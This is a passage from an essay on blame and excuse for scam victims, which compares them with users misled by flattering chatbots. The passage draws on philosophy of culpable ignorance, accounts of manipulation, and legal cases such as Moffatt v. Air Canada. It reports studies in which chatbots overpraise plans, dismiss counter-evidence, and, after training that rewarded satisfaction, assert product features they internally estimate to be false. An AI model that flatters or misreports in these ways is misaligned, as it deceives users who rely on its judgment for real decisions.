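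The philosopher Neil Levy argues that people are generally good at rejecting implausible claims, especially when a lot of money is involved. He suggests that victims like Eve are betting on a story they think is probably false. A lottery ticket offers only a future prize, but Eve could imagine that she already had a loving partner, and each payment helped her keep imagining this. Levy proposes testing this idea by having people bet on whether they had already won, but he reports no results. Eve's case does not clearly support his view. She went to the police when strangers demanded a ransom for Michael, and she realised the truth only when the police showed her where his photographs came from.

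If Levy is right about some victims, ignorance excuses them less than it excuses Ana, because they knew they were taking a risk. It still excuses them to some extent, because the scammer hid from them that they had no chance of winning, whereas a roulette player can know the odds as well as the casino does.

Loss of control, as well as lack of knowledge, can excuse a scam victim. Charlotte Cowles, a financial journalist, put $50,000 in a shoe box and handed it to a stranger, although she had told the man on the phone that she didn't believe he was a CIA agent. The scammers had kept her on the line for nearly five hours, frightened her and told her to speak to nobody. If anything excuses her, it is mostly that they had worn down her control over what she did.

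### When not knowing is one's own fault

Suppose Ana's bank had sent her a leaflet about fake advisers and she had thrown it away unread. The philosopher Holly Smith (1983) called this kind of failure a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves a person without knowledge she later needs. Philosophers trace blame for what someone does in ignorance back to such an act. The usual reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), is that people can't simply decide what to believe. If Ana is to blame for a false belief, it must be because of something she did or failed to do.

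Smith distinguished three positions on how far such ignorance excuses. On the conservative position, it does not excuse at all, so Ana is to blame for the payment as well as for discarding the leaflet. On the moderate position, it partly excuses the payment. On the liberal position, it excuses the payment completely, and she is to blame only for discarding the leaflet. She is then no more to blame than the thousands of other customers who may have done the same and never met a fraudster. This fits the idea that a loss can be far out of proportion to the imprudence that led to it.

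Michael Zimmerman in 1997 and Gideon Rosen in 2004 argued that people are to blame for an act done in ignorance only if they are to blame for the ignorance. If Ana threw the leaflet away because she took it for advertising, she did that in ignorance too, so we have to ask whether she was to blame for that ignorance, and so on. On their view, the chain can end in blame only at an act that she performed while believing that, all things considered, she should not. Philosophers call this clear-eyed akrasia. An example would be putting the leaflet in the bin while thinking, "I really ought to read this."

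Few careless acts begin with clear-eyed akrasia, which means knowingly acting against one's own better judgment, so the strict view excuses most people who do harm in ignorance. Harman (2011) explains in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate* that Rosen went further, adding the premise that we never know that clear-eyed akrasia has occurred and concluding that we never know that anyone is blameworthy.

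The strict view appeals to people who want to defend scam victims, but it can also excuse scammers. Rosen and Zimmerman apply it to ignorance of right and wrong as well as to ignorance of facts. A fraudster who sincerely believed that gullible people deserve to lose their money would therefore be blameless, unless his belief traced back to something he did knowing it was wrong, and few defenders of Ana would accept that.

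FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, replies to both claims. Rosen doubts whether we can identify akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgment. FitzPatrick answers that he often knows, while eating a third helping of ice cream in a week, that he should not be eating it. People also admit to such failings, and guilt felt at the time is good evidence of them.

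His more important reply is that blame does not require akrasia. His example is Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in *It's a Wonderful Life*. Potter thinks his treatment of poor families is merely aggressive business, and he has never knowingly neglected to examine that opinion. But he has lived for years in the same town as people who disagree with him, and he dismisses them out of arrogance and complacency. In business he knows better than to rely on a single group of analysts with a stake in the answer, so he could have applied the same caution to his morals.

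FitzPatrick concludes that people are culpable for their ignorance if they could reasonably have been expected to avoid or correct it, given their abilities and opportunities, but failed to because of weakness of will or the culpable exercise of a vice. The vices he lists include overconfidence, laziness, incuriosity and self-indulgence.

The two views differ about Ana, depending on how she came to be ignorant. Suppose her country has a public register of licensed advisers.

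| How Ana came to be ignorant | Strict view | Avoidable-vice view |
|---|---|---|
| She checked a convincing copy of the register that the fraudster had made | Excused | Excused |
| She had never heard of the register and had no reason to look for one | Excused | Excused |
| She brushed off her sister's advice to check, sure that she could always spot a crook | Excused, unless her confidence traces back to a knowing failure | At fault, if she could reasonably have been expected to listen |
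| She believed that she ought to check but put it off because the offer closed that night | At fault | At fault |

The avoidable-vice view is more convincing about the sister's advice. If Ana gets three quotes before she lets anyone mend her roof, she knows it is worth checking what strangers tell her, and she could have applied that knowledge here. But FitzPatrick requires that exercising the vice be culpable in itself, and a fraudster can encourage a vice. If the adviser had spent weeks telling Ana what a shrewd judge of character she was, he would have caused some of her overconfidence.

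Levy, who wrote about scams much later, objected to FitzPatrick's account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they could decide to do by reasoning from what they already believe. Potter does not see his arrogance as a vice, so nothing he believes gives him a reason to change. The same would be true of Ana if she sincerely trusted her instincts. The objection is less persuasive if she had badly misjudged someone before, because she would then have had a reason of her own to doubt herself.

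Alexander Guerrero takes a position between the two. He holds that someone who is unsure whether an act is wrong can be to blame for doing it, because people should hold back when they don't know what harm they might do. This argument applies less clearly to a victim who suspects a scam and pays anyway, since the harm she risks is mostly to herself.

### Imprudence and wrongdoing

These theories of culpable ignorance are mainly about people who wrong someone else, such as Clifford's shipowner, whose passengers drown, and Potter, who ruins families. Ana's mistake harms Ana herself, who loses £10,000.

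Imprudence is a failure to look after one's own interests over time, and other people may not respond to it as they would to wrongdoing. If Ana was careless, a friend may fairly call her foolish, but she has not wronged the friend and owes nobody an apology. Some philosophers, including Kant, think that people have duties to themselves. Even if Ana broke such a duty, other people would have little standing to complain on her behalf.

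A careless victim can also wrong others. If half of the £10,000 belonged to her husband, Ana risked his money too, and he has a complaint. Sorell and Whitty mention relatives who blame victims for squandering a possible inheritance. These relatives have a weaker complaint than the husband because the money was not yet theirs.

Ana's imprudence does not make the fraudster less guilty, because responsibility is not a fixed sum to be divided between them. A thief who takes a bicycle from an unlocked shed is still a thief. Her imprudence may even count against the fraudster. Levy describes the theory that scammers deliberately put spelling mistakes and absurd details into their messages so that sceptical people drop out early and only the most trusting remain. If scammers choose their victims this way, they can hardly use the victims' trust as an excuse.

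### Known risks and prevention advice

Some criminologists think victims like Ana bear some of the responsibility. They study situational crime prevention, which tries to reduce opportunities for crime, partly by advising possible victims to lock their bicycles or ignore suspicious emails. One of them, Ronald Clarke, wrote in 2000 that people who take "a known or easily knowable risk" must bear some responsibility for the consequences. This view has some merit, because if Ana could have protected herself in ten minutes at no cost, it seems odd to judge the case without considering her choice.

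However, the argument conflates paying for a loss with deserving blame for it. It also depends on which risk the victim knew about. Ana knew that investment fraud exists, just as everyone who crosses a road knows that drivers can be drunk, but she did not know that this adviser was a fraud. Clarke's principle applies much better to a victim whose bank has named the fraudster than to one who had only heard of scams. "Easily knowable" is also less clear than it sounds, because a fraudster works to make the truth hard to discover.

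Critics object that this way of thinking, and perhaps the advice itself, encourages victim blaming. In *Situational Crime Prevention, Advice Giving, and Victim-Blaming* (2024), the philosopher Sebastian Holmen considers whether that makes such advice wrong. He argues that merely telling people what puts them at risk does not blame them, because blaming victims involves claiming that they did something wrong in the past, whereas advice is about the future.

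The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Responsibility and victim blaming* (2021) makes a related point about women attacked on poorly lit paths. People who blame them confuse cause with fault, and overlook that women cannot always choose a well-lit route and should not have to. But advising someone on how to reduce the risk is not in itself blaming them, and it would be wrong to withhold advice that could easily and greatly reduce it.

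Holmen thinks some criticism of victims is acceptable. In his example, shop owners keep their most expensive goods where thieves can easily take them, and the town tells them to move the goods because they are wasting police time. He argues that the town may hold them to this demand if they could meet it without much trouble. Such demands must also be morally reasonable, so nobody may demand that women stay out of public places to avoid assault. It seems reasonable to ask Ana to look up an adviser before sending him £10,000, but not to ask a lonely widower to treat every affectionate message as a crime.

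Advice can still cause blame indirectly. After a campaign about locking bicycles, people may have less sympathy for someone who left hers unlocked. Holmen finds this plausible but notes that there are no data for most kinds of advice. He takes the danger more seriously for advice meant to prevent crimes against women, because many people already dismiss or blame the victims of those crimes. He thinks even this advice can be justified if it prevents enough harm.

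Asking whether a scam victim shares responsibility can be a form of victim blaming, depending on how one asks. Sorell and Whitty deny that their own question blames victims, since victims often have no responsibility, and any they do have comes in degrees. They also think that the state of repeat victims makes it urgent to protect them. Blocking their payments at once could deny their agency, so others should first advise them conscientiously and step in only if that fails and the losses become unaffordable.

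Victims also blame themselves. Holmen cites psychological research, mostly on sexual assault and domestic abuse, which found that people who blame their character tend to suffer more than people who blame particular behaviour. Blaming behaviour sometimes helps people to cope, perhaps because they can change it. If the same is true of fraud, Ana would be better off thinking "I should have checked the register" than "I am a gullible person". Holmen knew of no study that had tested whether prevention advice makes victims blame themselves in either way.

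## The scam analogy examined: arguments for and against

Ana and Ben each lost £10,000 by relying on worthless advice. If nobody had warned Ana about her adviser, she deserves little or no blame, so the first premise of the analogy is true of her. The second premise, that she is excused because she lacked knowledge the fraudster had, is harder to assess because the fraudster also lied to her.

Suppose instead that the people behind the investment had also fooled Ana's adviser, and he had put his own savings into it. Her excuse would be just as good, because it depends on her having had good reason to believe something false.

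As the case of the misprinted trade statistics showed, Ben can have the same excuse even if nobody lied to him. The excuse also doesn't require the company to have known that chatbots overpraise plans. It would be even stronger if nobody had noticed that they do.

But lying does make the truth harder to find. A fraudster copies the official register, invents references and tells his victim to ignore her bank. Nobody did anything like that to Ben, and the company would not have tried to stop him from showing his plan to an accountant. This difference weakens the fourth premise, that users could not have closed the gap by taking reasonable care.

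A chatbot can still interfere with a check without anyone planning it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots sometimes dismissed counter-evidence that users brought to them. If Ben had come back from the accountant with objections and the chatbot had explained them all away, his position would have been closer to Ana's.

### What the company knows and Ben does not

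The third premise is that developers know more about their products than users do. Camille Carlton, policy director at the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, defends it in Clegg's *Shoggoths, Sycophancy, Psychosis, Oh My* (2025). She argues that developers have "asymmetric access to information" about their products and the most control over how they build and change them. She therefore holds developers responsible for harms that result from missing safeguards.

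An invented example shows what sort of information Ben lacks. Suppose one business plan in five is sound, and the chatbot praises 95% of sound plans. Ben assumes that it would praise only 20% of hopeless ones, as a frank friend might. On that assumption, praise raises the probability that his plan is sound from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 54%.

If the chatbot actually praises 90% of hopeless plans, the correct figure is only 21%, and the praise is almost worthless as evidence. The difference comes entirely from how often the chatbot praises bad plans. The company can measure that rate by giving the chatbot a thousand bad plans, but Ben has only his own. He could spend two minutes testing it with a deliberately silly plan, but he would have to be suspicious already to think of it.

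Repeated praise makes Ben's mistake worse. If he treats three compliments as three independent opinions, his estimate rises to about 96%, but the second and third add very little because all three came from the same source with the same leaning. Most people understand that asking the same enthusiastic relative three times does not produce three opinions, so Ben deserves some criticism for an error that has nothing to do with technology.

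The gap is also smaller for some users than the premise suggests. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes many ChatGPT users who noticed the flattery and found it irritating. One wrote that they wanted to scream after every response. People who complain about flattery have noticed it, so their comments can't show how many others miss it. Someone who skips past "Great question!" may still believe the favourable analysis that follows, without suspecting that the same tendency influenced it.

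### Why Ben trusted it

People judge advisers partly by signs that are hard to fake, such as patience, detailed knowledge and a good memory for what they were told. Ben's chatbot showed all of these. In the chat logs of delusional spirals, more than a third of the chatbots' messages contained a summary of what the user had said. A good summary from a person is evidence that they listened and thought, but a chatbot can produce one for any idea without effort.

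The comparison with Ana fits less well here, because her adviser had no expertise. Ben's chatbot may have corrected his spreadsheet and drafted a decent contract that same morning. That competence made the chatbot more reasonable to trust, so Ben has a better excuse than someone who believed an obvious quack. But it also makes "scam" a less accurate description, because much of what the chatbot gave him was useful.

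People also defend themselves against flattery by asking what the flatterer wants. In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues contrast human flattery, which is intentional and self-interested, with chatbot flattery, which they describe as a by-product of training that looks much the same. If Ben asks what the chatbot wants from him, he will find nothing, because it won't ask for a loan or a share in the business, and he will wrongly conclude that its praise is sincere.

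In *AI's Honey Trap*, Mishra (2024) recalls his 2006 study, in which people took a computer's praise at face value. People have since had years of practice with chatbots, but Josh Au Yeung, a neurology registrar at King's College London who has tested chatbots' responses to delusions, thinks their defences against flattery still fail. He told Clegg that people would run from a stranger in the street who was this sycophantic, but that they form a connection with a chatbot and trust it. This is plausible, but it is only an observation.

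The company has a financial reason to leave things as they are. Cheng and colleagues argue that flattery increases users' trust and reliance, and that developers have little incentive to curb it because it drives engagement. However, the company gains from Ben's reliance rather than from his loss, since he will probably cancel his subscription if he is ruined. This makes the company more like a pub than a scammer. A pub landlord doesn't want customers to crash on the way home, but he still has a reason to keep serving them because he profits when they drink.

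Finally, Ben's mistake looks more obvious to us than it did to him, because we know from the example that his plan was hopeless. In the logs, one chatbot told a user that his idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP" (intellectual property). A user who reads such a message after weeks of slightly weaker compliments may see nothing odd in it, even though it is comic out of context. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, but these conversations had gone badly wrong, so the rate in ordinary use is presumably lower.

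A fair judge would show Ben's plan to people who did not know how it turned out. If half of them liked it, he made an ordinary misjudgment, but if they all laughed at it, he looks careless even without hindsight.

### Nobody meant Ben to lose his money

The most important objection is about intent. Ana's adviser set out to take her money, whereas nobody at Ben's company wanted him to lose anything. Its staff may sincerely believe in the product and use it for their own plans. This makes the company less blameworthy than Ana's adviser, but it may still have manipulated Ben.

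On one influential account, manipulation requires intent. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if its targets are unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. This covertness distinguishes manipulation from persuasion, which openly offers reasons, and from coercion, which openly removes options. People who discover they have been manipulated feel "played".

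Ben would probably feel that way if he learned how the chatbot treated other people's plans. But it is doubtful that the company meets the definition, because it may have tuned the chatbot to give answers people liked without intending to hide anything.

The philosopher Michael Klenk drops the requirement of secrecy and replaces it with carelessness. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk gives two conditions for acting manipulatively:

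- The manipulator aims to make someone do, think or feel something by a certain method.
- The manipulator disregards whether that method shows the person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

To apply this, we ask whether the manipulator would have chosen the same method even if the method revealed no reasons. Suppose the company behind Ben's chatbot tuned its answers to please him so that he would keep using it. The company acted manipulatively if it would have kept the tuning whether or not the praise had anything to do with the merits of his plan.

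Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, applies the idea to automated testing, in which software shows visitors two versions of a website and adopts the more effective one. The winner may include a deceptive design that the site's owner never asked for. Klenk thinks the owner can still be acting manipulatively, because he did not care how the design achieved its effect. Klenk similarly describes a fraudster who uses AI to write a fake message from a child in distress. The fraudster wants whatever gets the parent to pay, and would use another method if it worked better. On this account, a careless company is like the fraudster in not caring how it influences people, as long as the method works, although only the fraudster wants to cheat anybody.

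The two conditions fit the company's attempt to keep Ben as a user, but not his £10,000 investment, which the company never aimed at. To blame the company for the investment, we still have to show that the loss was foreseeable. Klenk also does not treat all manipulation as wrong. Parents who influence small children without explaining the reasons would count as manipulative, as would much ordinary selling. Showing that the company manipulated Ben is therefore not enough to show that it acted wrongly.

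Klenk rejects the claim that manipulation must be hidden, partly because some manipulation is obvious to the target. In his example, Zaire works in online marketing and knows exactly why she is seeing advertisements for baby products as she approaches 30. She had not planned to have children, and the advertisements still make her doubt herself. If manipulation had to be hidden, this would not count, because she knows what the marketers are doing. Klenk thinks the test should be what the marketers do, whether or not Zaire notices. Requiring secrecy could also suggest that victims are at fault for failing to uncover influence they might have noticed, and it encourages governments to educate the public when they ought to regulate the manipulators.

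This is a good argument about manipulators, but it helps Ben less, because his excuse is that he did not know what the praise was worth. Zaire knows, so if anything excuses her, it is a lack of control, since the advertisements worked on her anyway. The account of Susser and colleagues supports the comparison with fraud better, because people who can't see an influence have a kind of knowledge gap. Klenk's account describes the company's conduct better, so a defender of the analogy has to use both.

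*Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) tries to combine them. It defines manipulation as hidden and intentional, but the manipulator need only intend an outcome and neglect the fact that the influence is hidden. This fits Ben's company fairly well, if it wanted him to return and gave no thought to whether he could tell why he kept coming back.

Researchers have also proposed dropping intent when judging the software itself. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) suggested that a language program's output could be manipulative without any intent, and conceded that its definition might cover a joke or a story with a twist. But to decide whom to blame for manipulative output, we still have to look at what people at the company did.

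### Speech that is indifferent to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who have to know or believe the truth in order to hide it, from what he called bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true as long as it has the effect they want. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that a language model can fit the second description even though it has no intentions ("bullshit without bullshitter"), because training may reward it for sounding convincing whether or not it is accurate.

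Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure this indifference. They first estimated how probable the model itself took a statement to be, a number *p* between 0 and 1. They then recorded whether the model asserted the statement (*y* = 1) or denied it (*y* = 0). Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |*r*(*p*, *y*)|,

where *r* is the correlation between the two. Take a sales assistant with four products. It puts the probability that each is waterproof at 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If it calls only the first two waterproof, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it calls only the last two waterproof, the correlation is −1 and the index is again 0, because a consistent liar also keeps track of the truth. If it calls one likely and one unlikely product waterproof and denies it of the other two, its claims are unrelated to its estimates and the index is 1. An assistant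 that wants to please and calls three of the four waterproof scores about 0.42.

Liang and colleagues had a small model, Llama-3-8b, help customers in a simulated shop. Each customer wanted a product with a certain feature, and the cheapest product either had it, lacked it or had no information about it. After training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction, the share of answers claiming that the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the information was missing, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the model had been told that the feature was absent. The model's internal estimates did not become correspondingly less accurate, so it seemed to still track the truth internally but became much less likely to report it.

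The experiment shows what rewarding satisfaction can do, but it used a small model that is now old and rewarded satisfaction directly in training, so it does not show how Ben's chatbot behaves. Yang and colleagues found that preference training added little to the existing sycophancy in the small models they tested.

Still, the idea of indifference answers one defence that a company might offer, which is that it never knew Ben's plan was bad. Suppose a used-car dealer assures every customer that the brakes are sound without checking them. He doesn't know that one car's brakes are faulty, and he would be sorry to hear of a crash. He is to blame anyway, because he would have said the same about any car. A company that rewards its chatbot for pleasing people, and never checks whether the praise is deserved, is in much the same position.

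If a company checks whether the praise for its product is accurate, concludes that it mostly is, and turns out to be wrong, the company was mistaken rather than indifferent to the truth. Belief in the product is therefore a real defence, but only if the company has tried to find out whether the belief is true.

### Fraud, negligence and the bank

In law, fraud generally requires that the speaker knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true, while negligent misrepresentation requires only carelessness. Negligent misrepresentation seems to better describe most of what could have happened to Ben.

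In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave a customer a refund policy that did not exist. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed the customer a duty of care, the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, the airline made the statement negligently, the customer relied on it, and he lost money as a result.

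Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024). It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. According to Manatt's *AI Gone Wild*, the tribunal also questioned why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

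Ben, too, relied on a statement and lost money. The other findings are harder to apply to his case. Air Canada sets its own refund policy, so it had the correct answer, while "This is a brilliant idea" is an opinion about the future. But an opinion from an apparently informed source implies some grounds for it. If the chatbot would have said the same about almost any plan, that implication was false, even though nobody could have known for certain how the business would turn out.

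It is also unclear whether a company owes such a duty to someone in Ben's position. Young (2026), in *When chatbots mislead*, points out that English misrepresentation law depends on human intention and agency, which are hard to find when a system acts autonomously. Counsel's *chatbots duty of care* says English courts have not yet settled the scope of the duty for chatbot advice.

*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), an American case, supports the opposite conclusion from *Moffatt*. In this defamation claim over false chatbot output, a Georgia court gave weight to evidence that the company was working hard to reduce errors. The law firm Benesch concluded that courts will not yet treat every false output as the company's fault, and noted that chatbots, unlike human professionals, come with a disclaimer about accuracy. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*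 suggests that a company might still be at fault if it designed or trained a model recklessly, or failed to correct false statements after someone reported them. These are human decisions, so a court would not need to find any intention in the software.

Negligent misrepresentation therefore describes Ben's case better than fraud does. But it somewhat weakens his position, because if he complains of carelessness, people will naturally ask how careful he was.

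An AI company might prefer to be compared with Ana's bank, which failed to stop a payment it perhaps should have noticed but did not invent the fraud or want it to succeed. Like the bank, the company serves many satisfied customers, gains little from any one loss and may be able to see warning signs that a customer cannot. But a bank that misses a fraud has failed to catch someone else's lie, whereas the false praise in Ben's case came from the company's own product.

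A closer comparison is a bank that runs its own advice desk and pays its advisers according to how pleased customers feel as they leave. No adviser wants anyone to lose money, but some would learn to praise bad plans, and the bank could foresee this from how it pays them. We would blame the bank for paying advisers this way, and continue to blame it if it kept doing so after complaints. We would also expect a customer with £10,000 at stake to look at some figures himself.

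Courts may instead treat a chatbot as a defective product. A Florida federal court allowed for this possibility in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), as a presentation from George Mason University explains. Ben's case would then depend on whether the design was unreasonably dangerous, and he may not need to show that anyone made a careless statement to him.

### What Ben could have done

One of several objections about users is that most of them benefit. A fake investment is bad for everyone who buys it, while a chatbot may help a thousand people with their work for every person harmed like Ben. This is a good reason to keep the product, but it would excuse the flattery only if the benefits depended on flattery. In an article on ArcaMax, philosophers who study such conversations point out that a chatbot can be tactful without being sycophantic. If so, the company could have kept most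 of the benefit and removed much of the danger.

The company could reply that users want the flattery. When OpenAI replaced a flattering version of ChatGPT with a more reserved one in 2025, subscribers protested. People can miss praise even when they know it is automatic. In *on chatgpt psychosis and llm sycophancy*, one user of a less effusive model admits that it stings slightly to no longer be told "Great idea!". But wanting praise for comfort is different from wanting it as advice. Ben may have enjoyed the compliments, but he still needed to know whether the business would work.

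Another objection is that Ben asked for the opinion and steered the exchange. As the comparison with fiction showed, this does not by itself shift the blame to him. Ana also asked for her adviser's opinion, and asking for advice is usually responsible. Ben's share of the blame depends on how he steered. If he never mentioned that two identical businesses in his town had closed that year, even a frank adviser would have been working from a false picture, and much of the fault would be his. If he described everything honestly and merely sounded hopeful, he did what most people do when they ask for advice, and a good adviser allows for that.

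Companies also point to the disclaimer under the chat window, which says that the chatbot can make mistakes. But Ben couldn't learn from this in which direction the mistakes tend to go. A shopkeeper who hears only that his scales are sometimes wrong may weigh everything twice, which doesn't help if they always read two kilos too light. If he knew that, he would add two kilos. Asking the chatbot again was useless to Ben for the same reason. A warning that the chatbot tends to praise business plans regardless of their merits would count heavily against him, much more than a general warning about errors does.

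The objection that Ben could easily have found critics is harder to answer. He could have asked an accountant, searched for similar businesses or shown the plan to his sister. Ana could have checked a register, but only if the fraudster had not copied it. The tribunal's remark about double-checking in *Moffatt* is little help to Ben, because it concerned consistency within one company's website, and he could have consulted sources outside the company.

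The best defence of Ben is that he thought he had already consulted a critic. People stop looking for a second opinion once they believe they have a good first one, and he may have asked the chatbot to be harsh. This explains why he didn't look further, and it probably excuses him for the first few days. The excuse is less convincing after three weeks, with £10,000 about to leave his account. Talking once to somebody unconnected to the chatbot would have taken very little effort. Unless Ben had a special reason not to do so, he seems to deserve a little more blame than Ana, though far less than the size of his loss would suggest.

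### Treating adults as dupes

A broader objection is that excusing users insults them. On this view, adults are responsible for their choices, including those that turn out badly, and a person who would have taken the credit if his business had succeeded should take the blame when it fails.

John Mac Ghlionn's *A New Psychosis Consuming America*, in The American Spectator, argues this position forcefully in the case of people who lose touch with reality after long conversations with chatbots. Mac Ghlionn describes a California lawyer who deteriorated after very long sessions with ChatGPT but had a history of temporary psychosis, which his wife recognised at once. He argues that people in such a state have always seized on whatever was available, including conspiracy tracts and political pamphlets. He calls chatbots "accelerants, not instigators" and complains that it is easier to blame technology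 than to admit that free will exists. He also sees a double standard in which society calls working-class people reckless when they numb themselves with drink, but invents a new disorder for professionals who stay up all night with a chatbot.

He concedes that chatbots can magnify existing problems and that the risks to children are profound. He is also right that an existing illness may explain much of what happened to the lawyer, and that one case can't show that a chatbot caused it. The double standard deserves attention too, although more sympathy for drinkers would also remove it.

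But the argument does not clear the companies of responsibility. Someone who pours petrol on a fire is responsible for the extra damage, whoever lit it. A chatbot is also not quite like the pamphlets. The writer who admits to missing the compliments remarks in the same post that "Bibles don't talk back". A chatbot can develop a user's own theory further each night and answer his doubts about it, which a pamphlet cannot do.

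Mac Ghlionn's article attributes these breakdowns to untreated mental illness, but also faults people for not accepting responsibility. These claims are in tension because psychosis is among the conditions most likely to weaken a person's control. If illness is the main cause, the appeal to free will is weakest in the cases he discusses. It is much stronger against Ben, who was healthy and had three weeks to think.

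We can excuse Ben without denying his autonomy. Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that anyone who claims manipulative technology reduces autonomy needs evidence for it. Saying that Ana made a sensible decision on false information doesn't insult her, and the same can be true of Ben. If he takes credit for hard work when a venture succeeds, it is fair to hold him responsible for laziness when one fails, but not for lacking information he had no way to get.

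People who accept the comparison with a con do not always excuse the victim. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, endorses an essay that likens chatbots to psychics, who make general statements that each listener takes to be about himself. In *LLMs aren't very bright. Why are so many people fooled?*, Marcus accepts that chatbots con people without meaning to, but concludes that believers "have played themselves". His low opinion of the models' abilities is out of date, but his remark shows that the comparison does not settle who is to blame, since it still matters whether the believers could have known better.

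### Gambling, tobacco and guns

Two psychiatrists argued about this division of responsibility in letters to *Innovations in Clinical Neuroscience* in 2026. Joseph Pierre and colleagues had described a woman who developed psychosis while using a chatbot. They suggested that treating chatbots as superhuman or godlike might be a risk factor, and that a better understanding of what these products are, or "AI literacy", might help prevent such cases.

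Amandeep Jutla of Columbia University objected that this shifted attention from the developers to the users. Developers chose a conversational interface although researchers had known since the 1960s how readily people attribute a mind to a program that converses. They gave their products mystical-looking logos, and their executives compared the products to experts with doctorates. Jutla argued that users who revere a chatbot are responding predictably to its design and marketing rather than misunderstanding it, and that education alone can't overcome this response. He noted that the woman in the case had extensive experience with the technology and understood how it worked.

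Jutla compared the companies to the gambling industry, which he said had steered research and policy towards problem gamblers and away from its own practices. His point is mainly about where experts direct their attention, and it resembles Klenk's worry that governments find it easier to educate the public than to restrain manipulators. It does not imply that gamblers are blameless or that teaching people about chatbots is useless. The case of one knowledgeable patient proves that understanding does not always protect people, but a single case can't establish how often it does.

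In his reply, Pierre agreed that companies should make chatbots less sycophantic and better at recognising mental illness. But he preferred to compare chatbots with tobacco and guns rather than scams, because he thinks consumers and manufacturers of those products should share responsibility for preventing harm. He observed that the tobacco and gun industries often made their products safer only after regulation and class actions. He doubted that chatbot companies would do better, because the backlash against the less flattering version of ChatGPT suggested that the flattery that endangers some users also makes the product popular.

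So the two men disagree less than their comparisons suggest. Both want safer products, and neither trusts the companies to provide them voluntarily. They still disagree about how much to expect of users, which depends partly on what users know. A smoker today has read the warning on the packet, and a gun owner knows that a gun can kill. Ben had no comparable warning about praise. Gamblers know that the casino wins on average, so the excuse for those who can't stop is usually a lack of control rather than ignorance, as it is for the man who scrolls until three in the morning.

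Other comparisons leave more responsibility with the user. In a 2023 article that James summarises in *Negligent AI Speech*, the legal scholar Bambauer proposes that courts start by treating AI output like search results or mass media when deciding what duties a company owes. But if Ben had searched for his business idea, he would probably have seen some rivals and perhaps a few failures, but no praise for his own brilliance.

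In the Ryan Institute on Complexity's podcast *Chatbots Don't Fool Us, We Fool Ourselves* (2026), the magician Joshua Jay offers a gentler comparison, with magic shows. Audiences expect the magician to fool them, and their own minds create much of the illusion. Chatbot users may fool themselves in a similar way, but they cannot always tell when the trick is over. Even at a magic show, the audience agrees to be fooled only by the tricks, and that agreement would hardly excuse a magician who sold misleading stock tips from the stage.

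| Comparison | What might excuse the user | Who carries most of the responsibility | Why it fits Ben poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | Hidden facts and lies | The fraudster | Nobody planned his loss |
| Bank that misses a fraud | Somebody else's lies | The fraudster, then perhaps the bank | There was no outside fraudster |
| Bank's own advice desk | Reasonable trust in an adviser | The bank, with some care expected of the customer | The chatbot was a general product, not a financial service |
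| Defective product | A hidden danger | The manufacturer | The flattery pleased many users |
| Search results | Very little | The user | The answers were written for him and leaned towards praise |
| Casino | Weakened control | Disputed between operator and gambler | He did not think he was gambling |
| Cigarettes | Addiction or concealed risks | Shared | He had no specific warning |
| Guns | Usually nothing | Mostly the user, partly the maker | The danger was not obvious |
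| Magic show | Not needed, since the audience agreed | Nobody, if the trick stays on stage | He wanted real advice |

The advice desk is the closest comparison, because it includes both a company that rewards pleasing answers and a customer who had a good reason to ask. It suggests that the company should bear most of the responsibility for Ben's loss if it could have foreseen the problem, and that Ben should bear some because he staked £10,000 on a single source.

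### Three questions of fact

How far that judgment holds for real users depends on facts that no comparison can supply.

1. **Can users detect the influence?** If most people can tell when a chatbot's verdict is biased in their favour, Ben should have noticed too, and the fourth premise fails. The irritated ChatGPT users show that some people notice something, but not whether they can recognise a biased verdict when they want to believe it.
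2. **Would knowing about it protect them?** Disclaimers and AI literacy are useful only if it would. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user is vulnerable to a sycophantic chatbot. If real users remain vulnerable after a clear warning, their excuse becomes less like Ana's and more like Zaire's.
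3. **What did companies know?** A company that had measured how often its chatbot praised bad plans, and said nothing, is much closer to the fraudster than one that had looked for the problem and missed it. A company that never looked is in the position of the car dealer.

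## Whether users can detect flattery and whether warnings protect them

Researchers have used mathematical models and experiments on several thousand people to study whether users can detect a chatbot's flattery and whether knowing about it protects them.

### How a rational user can spiral

To find out whether a delusional spiral requires a foolish user, Chandra and colleagues modelled one who reasons perfectly. The user is unsure about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or, in Ben's case, whether his business plan is sound. Suppose the plan is hopeless but Ben starts out giving it a 50% chance. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

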